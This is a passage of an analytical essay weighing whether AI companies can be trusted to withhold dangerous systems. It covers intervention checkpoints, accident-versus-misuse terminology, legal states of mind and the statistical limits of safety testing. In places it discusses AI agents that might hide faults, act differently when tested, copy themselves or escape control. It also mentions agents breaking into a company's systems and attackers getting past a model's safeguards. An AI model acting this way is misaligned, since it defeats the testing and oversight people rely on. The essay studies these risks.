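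These two cases show that even a very large penalty may not stop a company from cutting corners. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid a $20 billion bill, but its managers took the risk anyway. The cases don't show that cutting corners is usually profitable, because both companies survived, and those that went under are easier to forget. The same page cites a July 2025 headline saying that Elon Musk's company xAI won a US Department of Defense contract while the most advanced version of its chatbot was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. That is weaker evidence, since a customer may put up with an embarrassing chatbot and still refuse a dangerous one.

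The comparison with aviation has another weakness. Aeroplanes became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes, each of which did limited damage. Carlsmith thinks there is much less room for trial and error with a capable agent that could copy itself and become harder to stop as it gained power. He compares such an agent to an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone. A laboratory holding that virus would need to be far safer than a bridge or an airliner, and he finds the record of high-security laboratories and nuclear plants far from comforting. Engineers also understand the physics of a plane part by part, whereas developers often cannot explain how the AI systems they train work. Unlike a plane, an AI system might also try to look safer than it is.

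Governments also supply much of the pressure to be safe in the industries that sceptics hold up as examples. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that without enough regulation and clear standards, makers of self-driving cars will cut corners to reach the market quickly. Carlsmith partly credits regulation and liability for the absence of a race to the bottom in the drug industry. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, grants some merit to the more optimistic view that competition will make AI companies behave responsibly without government help. That view does have some merit, but only for harms that customers notice and can blame on the seller.

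Guest and colleagues suggest licences, so that a government body with less to gain from a release could block it. They also suggest a "windfall clause", under which developers would give away profits above some very high level and so have less reason to take risks. Finally, they want to limit how many actors can release dangerous systems, for instance by controlling access to the largest computing clusters and guarding finished models against theft. All of these measures would bring the developer's decision closer to the one society would make, without depending on customers.

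Narayanan and Kapoor set out the drawbacks of extraordinary government intervention in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which responds to a case for restricting what companies can release. They would rather make society more resilient, though they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for this. Their position is coherent, but it makes the comparison with drugs harder to use, since drug companies hold back unproven products largely because the law forbids their sale.

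Penalties also work only if people find out what went wrong, and a company that expects to keep a failure quiet has less reason to fear for its reputation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes from the case that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events, and that the European duty to report them has important limits. It cites two other incidents, from May and June 2026, as examples of the risk that companies will underreport.

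### Chances to step in

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the worry about an all-powerful and malevolent computer is "don't build one." When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was asked in 2016 about an AI that caused human extinction, he replied that people would surely notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he thought that AI did pose an existential risk, mostly through malicious use.

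Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain in more detail why they expect people to have time to change course. AI systems need electricity, chips, data centres and raw materials, all of which people provide for now. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to keep humanity alive, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were fully automated. That would take a long time because robotics is progressing much more slowly than software, and people could reconsider at every major step. They could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

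Richards and colleagues treat these steps as red flags, and conclude that we will know in advance when the danger becomes credible. They consider the objection that an AI could persuade people to build its power stations for it, and propose training people to resist manipulation, as companies already train staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

They think AI could accidentally cause millions of deaths, for example through unexpected behaviour in an autonomous nuclear weapons system, and that a flawed and not very intelligent system is more likely to do this than a superintelligence. Their doubts are about extinction, so someone could accept their whole essay and still expect well-meaning people to cause an enormous disaster.

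Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this line of thought from public statements and call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They do not claim that any one critic accepts every premise. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several distinct checkpoints.
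2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and keeping or losing the ability to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint they encounter, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent an existential threat from superintelligent AI by making appropriate decisions at these points.

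The conclusion is only about what people can do. For them to actually stop, somebody must recognise the checkpoint, see a reason to stop, have the authority to do so, and be willing to accept the losses. In the blackout, the company could have declined to build the agent, and the utilities could have declined to connect it. The engineers could have gone back to manual control at any time in those eight months, but they had no reason to because the agent was doing well.

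Waiting for a reason to intervene can also make the intervention more disruptive. If the utilities have let their control-room staff go, switching the agent off may cause the blackout they want to prevent. Swoboda and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale, where a superintelligence might embed itself so deeply in power grids, banks and communications that shutting it down would disrupt all of them. By then it might also have copied itself elsewhere, or broken into systems that people thought they were withholding from it. Swoboda and colleagues therefore put little trust in any checkpoint that comes after someone has built a superintelligence.

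Their reasoning relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's demanding definition of superintelligence, which must greatly outperform people in almost every field, including persuasion. Carlsmith's argument requires only agents that outperform the best people at some task that brings real power. Such an agent might be brilliant at chemistry but poor at breaking into computers, and people would then have a fair chance of stopping it after release. Carlsmith allows for this in a separate step on correction.

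Having many checkpoints helps less than it seems to, because the same cause could defeat all of them. If there were five, and each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system, only about 3% of such systems would pass them all. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the system hides its faults so well that nobody sees any reason to act. Then its chance of passing all five is about 22%, which includes the cases where it doesn't hide its faults but every checkpoint still fails to stop it. Adding a sixth checkpoint would only lower this to about 21%.

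Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful that people could decide against building a superintelligence at all. But people would have to recognise the danger before building it, and then cooperate to stop everyone from doing so. New abilities sometimes appear in AI models without warning, and the tools for inspecting a model's inner workings can give explanations that are plausible but wrong. Experts may therefore disagree about whether a system is dangerous, and companies that profit from going ahead have a reason to downplay the danger.

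Pinker's advice also works only if every developer follows it. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system and each was 95% likely to refrain, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would build it.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that developers will not cooperate, citing the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in AI development. No leading developer paused. They argue that if companies could not agree to stop when the profits from AI were still limited, nobody should expect them to act responsibly when the stakes are highest. But the evidence of danger was also limited in 2023. A company that ignored a general appeal might still hold back a particular system that had tried to escape its laboratory, or stop after a warning shot. The failed pause is good evidence that companies will not stop because of an argument alone, but much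 weaker evidence of what they would do if they had proof of danger.

### Danger through human fault

Another group of sceptics thinks the danger of AI comes from the people around it. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has blamed many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Others expect a rogue politician, or a system that follows careless instructions exactly, to cause trouble well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

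Swoboda and colleagues call the general version the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty covers the ordinary limits of human beings, including ignorance, bias, forgetfulness, selfishness and recklessness, and also the limits of organisations. It can affect how people design a system, how they use it and how they regulate it. The premises are roughly these:

1. AI poses an existential risk only where there is human frailty.
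2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailties responsible.
3. So people can reduce existential risk from AI in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues offer a counterexample to the first premise, which bears most directly on whether a catastrophe needs misuse. Several research groups work separately, each taking steps that are reasonable on their own, but somebody combines the results without attending to the risks and produces something dangerous. AI systems might also make some of the progress themselves, in which case people would not have made every important decision.

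A defender can reply that these cases involve frailty after all, because the researchers should have talked to each other, and whoever combined the results or handed research over to machines was careless. Swoboda and colleagues see some merit in this reply. But if every bad outcome counts as frailty once we trace the decisions behind it back far enough, the premise is true of bridges, medicines and every other technology, and we learn nothing specific to AI from it. To make the argument informative again, its defender has to say which failings matter and how to prevent them, which may require a close study of the very scenarios the argument is used to dismiss.

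The grid company's decision is clearly a case of frailty on only one of these readings. Its managers correctly estimate the risk at 5.5%, and release the agent because a rival is close. If frailty means stupidity, carelessness or malice, it is hard to say which of these they are guilty of, although one might accuse them of selfishness. If it also includes limited knowledge and the failure of competing firms to cooperate, they are frail, as everyone is. On that reading, a sceptic who accepts the first premise has conceded the main point to Carlsmith, who claimed only that his developers need not want anyone to come to harm.

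Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough. They note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's leading scientists, give very different estimates of the danger, so at least one set of experts must be badly wrong. And if a superintelligence could end humanity, people would probably have only one chance to respond correctly. They still agree with the sceptics that many serious risks would shrink if people dealt with familiar human failings, and that this is a good reason to regulate AI.

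Grace argues that the standard argument for existential risk from AI proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations. A corporation pursues goals, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals that humanity would want. "Maximise revenue" is useful for a while but could be disastrous if a sufficiently powerful company pursued it without limit. Corporations also have far more power than any individual, and they seek more of it. By the same reasoning, they should be about to destroy the world, but they cause serious problems that people and other organisations mostly keep under control.

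Someone who wants to keep the argument about AI has to say how corporations differ from AI systems. Grace herself suggests that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, and that they may not be clever or single-minded enough to take over. The first difference seems the most important, because to do something monstrous, a company would need thousands of employees to go along with it, and some of them would refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI system could run many copies of itself, and the copies might not object. Whether real AI systems would be clever and single-minded enough is an open question, and Grace is right that the argument needs an answer to it. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

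Her comparison is better evidence that people can correct a misbehaving system than that they would hold one back. Governments let a new corporation operate without first proving that it is harmless, then watch what it does and fine it or break it up if necessary. That works because one company's misconduct is rarely fatal to everybody else and usually comes to light eventually.

### Seeing the danger and being able to wait

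The sceptics are right about release only if someone sees the danger beforehand and is in a position to wait. In the cases they cite, one of these conditions is often missing. California's regulators had the power to stop Cruise's cars, but they saw what was wrong only once the cars were in service on public streets. Boeing's managers knew about the flaws in their flight control system before the crashes but were in a hurry to sell planes, and Volkswagen kept up its cheating for seven years.

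Drug regulation is the closest precedent for the sceptics' case. It requires companies to test a drug for dangers before selling it, and waiting for the results puts them at less of a disadvantage because competitors must run trials too. AI developers could be in the same position if they all had to run trials that a dangerous agent could not pass simply by behaving well while being tested.

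## How much intent deliberate misuse requires

Boeing's managers did not want the 737 MAX to crash, but they knew about flaws in its flight control system and kept selling it. If misuse requires a wish to do harm, the crashes were accidents, and an AI catastrophe would probably be an accident too, because almost nobody wants one. Under this definition, Carlsmith's argument requires only ordinary developers under ordinary pressure, whereas a catastrophe through misuse seems to require someone who wants to cause it.

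Some people object that this comparison depends on how we define misuse. The grid company's managers release an agent although they know it has a 5.5% chance of causing a disaster. If gambling with other people's lives counts as misuse, then misuse doesn't require malice either, and many of the releases Carlsmith describes are misuse too. Even people who misuse AI in the ordinary sense rarely want a catastrophe. They want money, secrets or power, which are common motives.

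### Krueger's case against both words

Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and compares it to climate change. He expects companies to release AI systems recklessly or negligently, without accounting for the harm to everyone else. He thinks this happens with any technology that can do great harm to outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. He points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, tells stories of doom full of teams racing each other and people talking themselves into cutting corners.

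If a catastrophe came about like this, the people responsible should have known better, and Krueger thinks some of them almost certainly would have. He does not accept good intentions or failure to predict the exact fault as excuses. He dislikes the word "accident" because it makes an obvious risk that people did not take seriously sound unpredictable.

But Krueger thinks "misuse" is just as misleading, because it suggests that somebody set out to do evil and that the technology did precisely what they wanted. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish, so they will accept some risk to the whole world in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

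Unlike some critics of the accident argument, Krueger therefore does not claim that reckless release is a form of misuse. He later clarified that he objects mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options. When Byrnes pressed him on catastrophes that nobody wanted, he answered, "A known side-effect is not an accident." His answer clearly covers a company that knows its agent will cause blackouts and accepts them. It less clearly covers the grid company, whose managers know only that a disaster might happen.

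### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

Several people who replied to Krueger's post thought he had misjudged the word "accident". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, associates it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with, and thinks engineers use it the same way. Another commenter, Seb Farquhar, thought the two positions were compatible. He read Krueger as describing unintended harms caused by somebody's negligence, which lie between accident and misuse.

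Rohin Shah had pointed out that people blame Boeing for its accidents. He thought the word "structural", not "accident", suggested that nobody in particular had done anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

*Proposal*, a forum post of May 2023, partly answers the worry that the word "accident" suggests bad luck. It recommends describing the danger from unaligned AI as an accident risk, in the same sense as an accident with heavy machinery, because society is much stricter about heavy machinery than it currently is about AI. A factory owner cannot satisfy a safety inspector by pointing to good intentions, one expert's brilliant plan, or what factories in China are doing. The word "accident" can therefore suggest regulation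 as easily as bad luck.

Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction between catastrophes that the people who switched on the AI intended and those they did not. He did not think a lack of intent excused anyone. A driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop has had an accident, even though anyone could have foreseen it.

As a test, Byrnes also asked whether Krueger would still object if every writer replaced "accident" with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the AI did not specifically intend and desire. Krueger still objected, because he thought readers would go on reasoning as if the result had been unforeseeable, and that the phrase wrongly implied there would be one identifiable piece of AI code for somebody to run. The first objection is about readers' habits, so it gives no reason to think Byrnes drew the line in the wrong place. The second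 matters more, because a catastrophe could come from many systems that different people released.

Another commenter, Evan Murphy, suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger thought this would backfire. Researchers who don't feel reckless might conclude that a warning about "recklessness risk" is meant for somebody else. People would also argue about developers' psychology instead of examining the AI's properties. Bensinger thought the problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

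Krueger's own account supports Bensinger here. If developers rationalise their decisions, as Krueger expects, they will sincerely deny being reckless and won't think a warning aimed at reckless people applies to them. But Bensinger's advice is about how to talk to developers. A company's state of mind still matters a great deal when a regulator or court decides how to treat it for releasing a dangerous system.

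### One release, four states of mind

Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely being able to predict it. Criminal lawyers have separate words for these. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US states' criminal laws, defines four states of mind. A person causes a result purposely if they consciously aim to cause it, and knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it, whether or not they want it. They are reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice one. Ignoring or missing the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave in the same situation.

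The grid company's decision could involve any of the four. If a manager has bet against the utilities' shares and approves the agent so that the grid will fail, he acts purposely.

Now suppose the engineers have found that the agent overloads the lines whenever a heatwave lasts more than a week, which happens every summer. The managers know the fault won't go away, but they want the sale and go ahead with it. They therefore cause the blackout knowingly, even though they would be glad if there were no fault.

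In the original version of the case, the managers know about the 5.5% risk and release the agent because a rival is close. This looks like recklessness. If they had instead seen that the agent passed its tests, but never asked how many dangerous agents also pass, they would not have been aware of the risk. They would probably have been negligent, because any competent engineer would have asked.

In a fifth version, the company used the best methods available, found no problem, and had no reason to suspect one, so it was not even negligent. The agent and the blackout could be identical in all five versions.

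The *Model Penal Code* offers support to both sides of the dispute. It defines "intentionally" as purposely, so only the manager who bet against the shares intended the blackout, which is close to where Byrnes draws the line. But if a law does not specify which state of mind an offence requires, the Code accepts purpose, knowledge or recklessness, but not negligence. Under that default, the managers who took a 5.5% risk belong with the saboteur, while those who never asked about the tests do not.

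Whether the managers are reckless depends on whether the risk they took was "unjustifiable". A surgeon may perform an operation with a 5.5% risk of death if the patient would otherwise die, and nobody would call that reckless. The grid company's managers could say that a rival was about to sell the utilities an equally dangerous agent, so holding theirs back would have saved nobody. The Code considers the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person, which include a rival's plans. Competitive pressure may therefore affect how we should judge a release as well as whether it happens.

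A weakness of this defence is that every company in a race can use it, and each is the rival that the others point to. It is much stronger for a company with good evidence about its rival than for one that has only assumed the worst. It doesn't apply if the main benefit of being first is the company's own profit, which is the kind of trade Krueger describes.

The grading also lets a company reduce its apparent guilt by not investigating its tests, because managers who investigate and then release the agent are reckless, while those who never investigate are only negligent. The Code partly closes this gap. When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, a person who is aware of a high probability that it is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. A manager who strongly suspects that the agent is misaligned, and cancels the test that would confirm it, could not claim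 not to have known. But 5.5% is not a high probability, and the rule does not cover someone who sincerely believes the agent is safe. Competition tends to produce that belief, because it gives everyone a reason to hope that the tests are good enough.

A company may also divide its knowledge among its staff. One engineer may know that the tests miss half the dangerous agents, while the manager who signs the contract knows only that the agent passed them. The Code can treat a corporation as a person, but someone still has to determine the corporation's state of mind.

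### Whether a foreseen side effect is intentional

The Code's definition of "intentionally" differs from what most people seem to mean by the word. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park, randomly assigning each to read one of two versions of a story. In one version, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

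Most people who read about harm (82%) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. The chairman's attitude to the side effect is the same in both stories, so the difference must come from whether the effect is good or bad.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story, to check whether the result depended on the corporate setting. In one version, a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers into the line of fire, knowing that some will die. In the other, the lieutenant moves soldiers out of the line of fire, which saves them. This time 77% called the harm intentional and 30% called the rescue intentional. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave an average of 4.8 for blame when the effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good.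 People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional.

Knobe had concluded in earlier work that people call an effect intentional only when someone is specifically trying to bring it about, but he later withdrew that conclusion. The philosopher Alfred Mele, who had held that side effects are never intentional, changed his mind after reading an early version of the paper. Others, including Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, questioned how much can be learned from how people use a word. Knobe responded in a later paper, noting that they did not dispute his finding about ordinary language. He had never treated ordinary usage as the final authority on what is intentional.

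The experiments give considerable support to Krueger's remark about known side effects. Most people would apparently refuse to call the chairman's pollution an accident, and many would go further than Krueger and call it intentional. *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, calls such cases "willful indifference". The category covers developers who knowingly let their systems do widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit or influence.

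But the grid company differs from the chairman's company in two ways. The vice-president says that the programme *will* harm the environment, which makes it a case of knowledge in the Code's sense, while the grid managers see about a one in eighteen chance of harm. The chairman also announces that he doesn't care, but well-meaning developers care and go ahead regardless. Knobe's experiments didn't vary either factor, so they don't show whether people would say that someone who takes a risk reluctantly causes the harm intentionally. They do suggest that people's judgements about intention partly follow their judgements about blame, which is a reason to be careful with any argument that classifies a release as deliberate in order to show that someone is to blame for it.

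### What investigators found about the Uber crash

Uber's fatal crash in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to judge the intent behind a real decision. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe's February 2019 account is right, the engineers who switched off the emergency brake knowingly traded safety for appearances. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adopted nine months later, describes a more complicated sequence of failures.

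The car's sensors detected the victim, a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds beforehand. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber had designed the software to use.

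When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm and gave the human operator time to take over. If the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a crash after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause the car to make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

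The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency brake on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

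Zwetsloot and Dafoe were therefore right that the disabled brake might well have prevented the death if it had been active. But detecting an object early did not mean that Uber's software had identified the danger early, and investigators recorded technical reasons for both braking decisions. Competition may still have played a part, since a company explaining itself to a federal agency has more reason to mention radar interference than a wish to impress its new chief executive. Still, the crash is weaker evidence for the effects of competitive pressure than the earlier account suggested.

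The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The investigators listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause, along with weak oversight by Arizona and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings.

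Nobody at Uber had the purpose of killing a pedestrian, or was practically certain that the car would kill one. The NTSB found that Uber trained its operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, yet tested software that did not expect such people. Uber was aware of the danger and did too little about it, which is close to recklessness. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately recognised how easily operators stop paying attention when the automation usually works, which is closer to negligence. The agency does not assign fault or use these legal labels, but its findings suggest that a company can be reckless about one danger and negligent about another in the same crash.

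Uber's fixes after the crash make its earlier choices harder to defend. It changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency brake could stay on, and it phased out the one-second delay. The technical conflict was real, but Uber could have solved it before the crash by spending more time on it.

The NTSB's document is formally a "Highway Accident Report", and much of it describes what Uber did badly. Wentworth and Shah said that engineers use the word "accident" this way.

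### Motive and access

People who deliberately misuse AI may also have fairly modest aims. A criminal gang could take control of the grid agent and demand a ransom. A foreign government could break into it to gather intelligence, or a general could use it to black out the capital during a coup. None of them needs to want millions of people to die. The gang would much prefer to collect the money without cutting the power, but it would still have a harmful purpose. Under the Code, a purpose can count even if it is conditional, and the gang means to cut the power unless somebody pays.

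The gang might then black out one city to show that it is serious, without realising that the failure will spread across the continent. If we count only people who want a catastrophe, we will leave out this gang and probably most of the people who could cause one through deliberate misuse.

The number of people with access matters as much as their motives. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups can use a dangerous system, and that each has a 0.1% chance of trying to do serious harm with it in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one tries that year is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. With only ten such actors, it is about 1%. A typical actor in this example would probably go centuries without trying, but a developer that releases a system widely can still greatly increase the risk of misuse without making anyone more malicious.

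A few people want mass destruction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He considers technologies that would, by default, almost certainly devastate civilisation once they existed. One possibility is a tool that makes mass killing easy, such as a do-it-yourself biology kit that lets anyone with basic training kill millions. If such a tool existed, even a tiny apocalyptic residual would be enough to cause that devastation.

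Bostrom's hypothesis also includes dangers that require no malice. A new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, so that two governments that both want peace have reason to attack out of fear. An industrial process might be very profitable for each company that uses it, while the combined side effects ruin the planet. An experiment might turn out to be far more dangerous than anyone had realised. Of these, the industrial process is closest to Krueger's comparison with climate change, and the experiment is closest to a company releasing a misaligned agent after tests found nothing wrong.

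Bostrom looks at what a technology allows, what people gain by using it, and how well societies can police individuals and restrain one another, rather than treating bad intentions as the common feature of these dangers. The rarity of people who want to destroy the world protects us from the biology kit only if few people have access to it, and offers no protection against the industrial process.

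### The skill that misuse needs

Most people who want to do enormous harm can't, so each actor's chance of trying has to be multiplied by their chance of succeeding. If *n* actors have access, each tries with probability *a* in a given year, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success that year is 1 − (1 − *as*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1,000 actors, a 0.1% chance that each tries, and a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one attempt is 63%, but the chance of at least one success is about 5%. If better tools raised the success rate to 50%, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 39%.

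A good deal therefore depends on how much AI improves the skills of novices. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of biology laboratory tasks, some with access to large language models and some without. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, so the models produced no measurable benefit on that outcome.

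The percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other, so one success more or less would have erased the difference. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out that the models helped somewhat or that they hindered. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. It does show that access to a capable model did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, however willing they were.

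In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which its AI model, Claude, did most of the work. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. They were skilled and had plenty of intent and backing, but still failed against most of their targets. According to Anthropic, Claude's output sometimes included false findings, which slowed the attackers down. This is a company's account of events involving its own product, so independent confirmation of the details would be useful.

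These two cases differ too much to combine into one estimate. Laboratory work requires practical skill, while an AI system can carry out much of a computer attack itself. An organised group may also already have the skill and need the model only to save labour. But both cases weaken the assumption that misuse becomes likely as soon as many people have a motive and a model. The espionage campaign also weakens the opposite assumption, that misuse requires someone who wants a catastrophe, because the group was apparently after information.

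### When the system escapes a malicious user

A would-be dictator who builds an AI system and then loses control of it is difficult to classify because people use "misuse" to answer two separate questions: whether the people in charge wanted to do harm, and whether the system did what they wanted. Answering the questions separately makes it possible to classify him as someone who wanted to do harm but whose system didn't do what he wanted.

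| What the people in charge want | The system does what they want | The system escapes their control |
|---|---|---|
| To do harm | The dictator takes power | The dictator's system pursues its own ends |
| To do no harm | The system is useful, though harm may still come from how several such systems interact | The grid agent causes the blackout |

Bensinger calls this case an accident, which makes sense if the aim is to predict what the system will do next or to design one that stays under control. The grid company could have the same technical failure, and the same technical work might prevent it in both cases.

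But the dictator's intentions affect whether anyone builds the system. He may value power enough to accept a risk that a company would refuse, or he may hide the project from everyone who could have warned him. One reply to *Proposal* makes a similar point about developers who are merely greedy and overconfident. They might deliberately switch on a dangerous system, believing that they can control it and grow rich from it. The reply's writer didn't think "accident" was an adequate word for the result.

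Keeping advanced systems out of the dictator's hands would prevent both the dictatorship and the loss of control. Better alignment would prevent only the loss of control, and would help him take power because his system would obey him. Bensinger thought the risk of global totalitarianism would be small but not negligible if people solved the alignment problem. He worried more about developers doing lesser but lasting damage because they were too sure of their own moral views.

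Harm is also possible when no one is malicious and every system obeys. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which both sides use advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire. He thought neither side need have been a "bad actor", so the case is not obviously misuse. It is also not an accident in his sense, because the systems did what their operators wanted.

Many real cases will involve both a malicious user and a careless developer. In the espionage campaign, the attackers meant to break into other people's computers, but they could use Claude for this only because they got past Anthropic's safeguards. A developer that releases a system knowing its safeguards are weak may have played a reckless part in a user's deliberate crime, but the term "misuse" mainly describes what the user did.

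### Comparing the two risks without counting villains

Even if few people want a catastrophe, it does not follow that accidents are more likely than misuse. Some people want something else and are willing to do great harm to get it, and the likelihood of misuse depends on how many people have access to AI and how capable they are. The comparison also depends on whether a company's decision to knowingly take a serious risk by releasing a system counts as an accident or as misuse. Classifying every such release as misuse would make misuse look much more common without any change in what companies do.

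Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers each release one agent with the same 5.5% chance of causing a disaster as the grid company's. If the risks are independent, there is about a 43% chance that at least one agent causes a disaster. For the 1,000 potential attackers, the yearly chance of at least one success was about 5% with poor skills and 39% with good ones. Either route could easily be the more dangerous under different assumptions about access, skill or testing, so comparing them requires evidence about those things, not just a count of the people who want to end the world.

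If none of the 1,000 attackers intended harm, the risk from attackers would fall to zero, but the 43% risk from the ten developers would stay the same because none of them wanted a disaster. A critic may be right to call these developers reckless, but this doesn't refute the argument that people who want no harm could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument already includes overconfident and indifferent developers.

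The critics have an advantage on the question of what to do about it. The threat of prosecution or a large enough fine can deter managers who know they are taking a 5.5% risk, because they have something to weigh it against. Managers who never asked how reliable their tests were may need a rule that forces them to ask. Neither the penalty nor the rule would have helped the company that used the best available methods, found nothing wrong and had no reason for suspicion. It could have avoided the blackout only with better tests.

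## Whether developers can tell that a system is safe

A company can thoroughly test an AI agent for a power grid, find nothing wrong, and still release a dangerous system. The fault may be too rare to appear during testing, or it may appear only in conditions that the tests leave out, such as a long heatwave. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. More testing can reveal rare faults, but it does little to reveal faults that the tests could never trigger.

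### Rare failures

Suppose engineers run the agent 3,000 times in conditions typical of real use, and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, the upper bound *p* after *n* runs without a failure satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

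A system that people use a million times a day could therefore fail 1,000 times a day without contradicting those 3,000 clean runs. It may well fail much less often, or never, but the tests do not establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs in total if one of them fails.

The testing requirement is stricter when a single failure could be a disaster. To be 95% confident that its agent has less than a 1% chance of causing a blackout in its first eight months, the grid company would need about 200 years of simulated operation without a blackout.

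Aviation engineers faced the problem of verifying safety decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Estimating the failure rate well would require several failures, and so take even longer.

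In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how likely software that has not yet failed is to keep working. If an observer knows only that it has run for a time *c* without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is *c*/(*c* + *t*). After eight months on the grid without failure, the agent would have only an even chance of another eight, and a one in ten chance of six more years.

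Engineers usually know something about what they have built, and this can justify more confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that 1,000 hours of testing can support the claim that software will probably run for a million hours only if the engineer more or less believed it beforehand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

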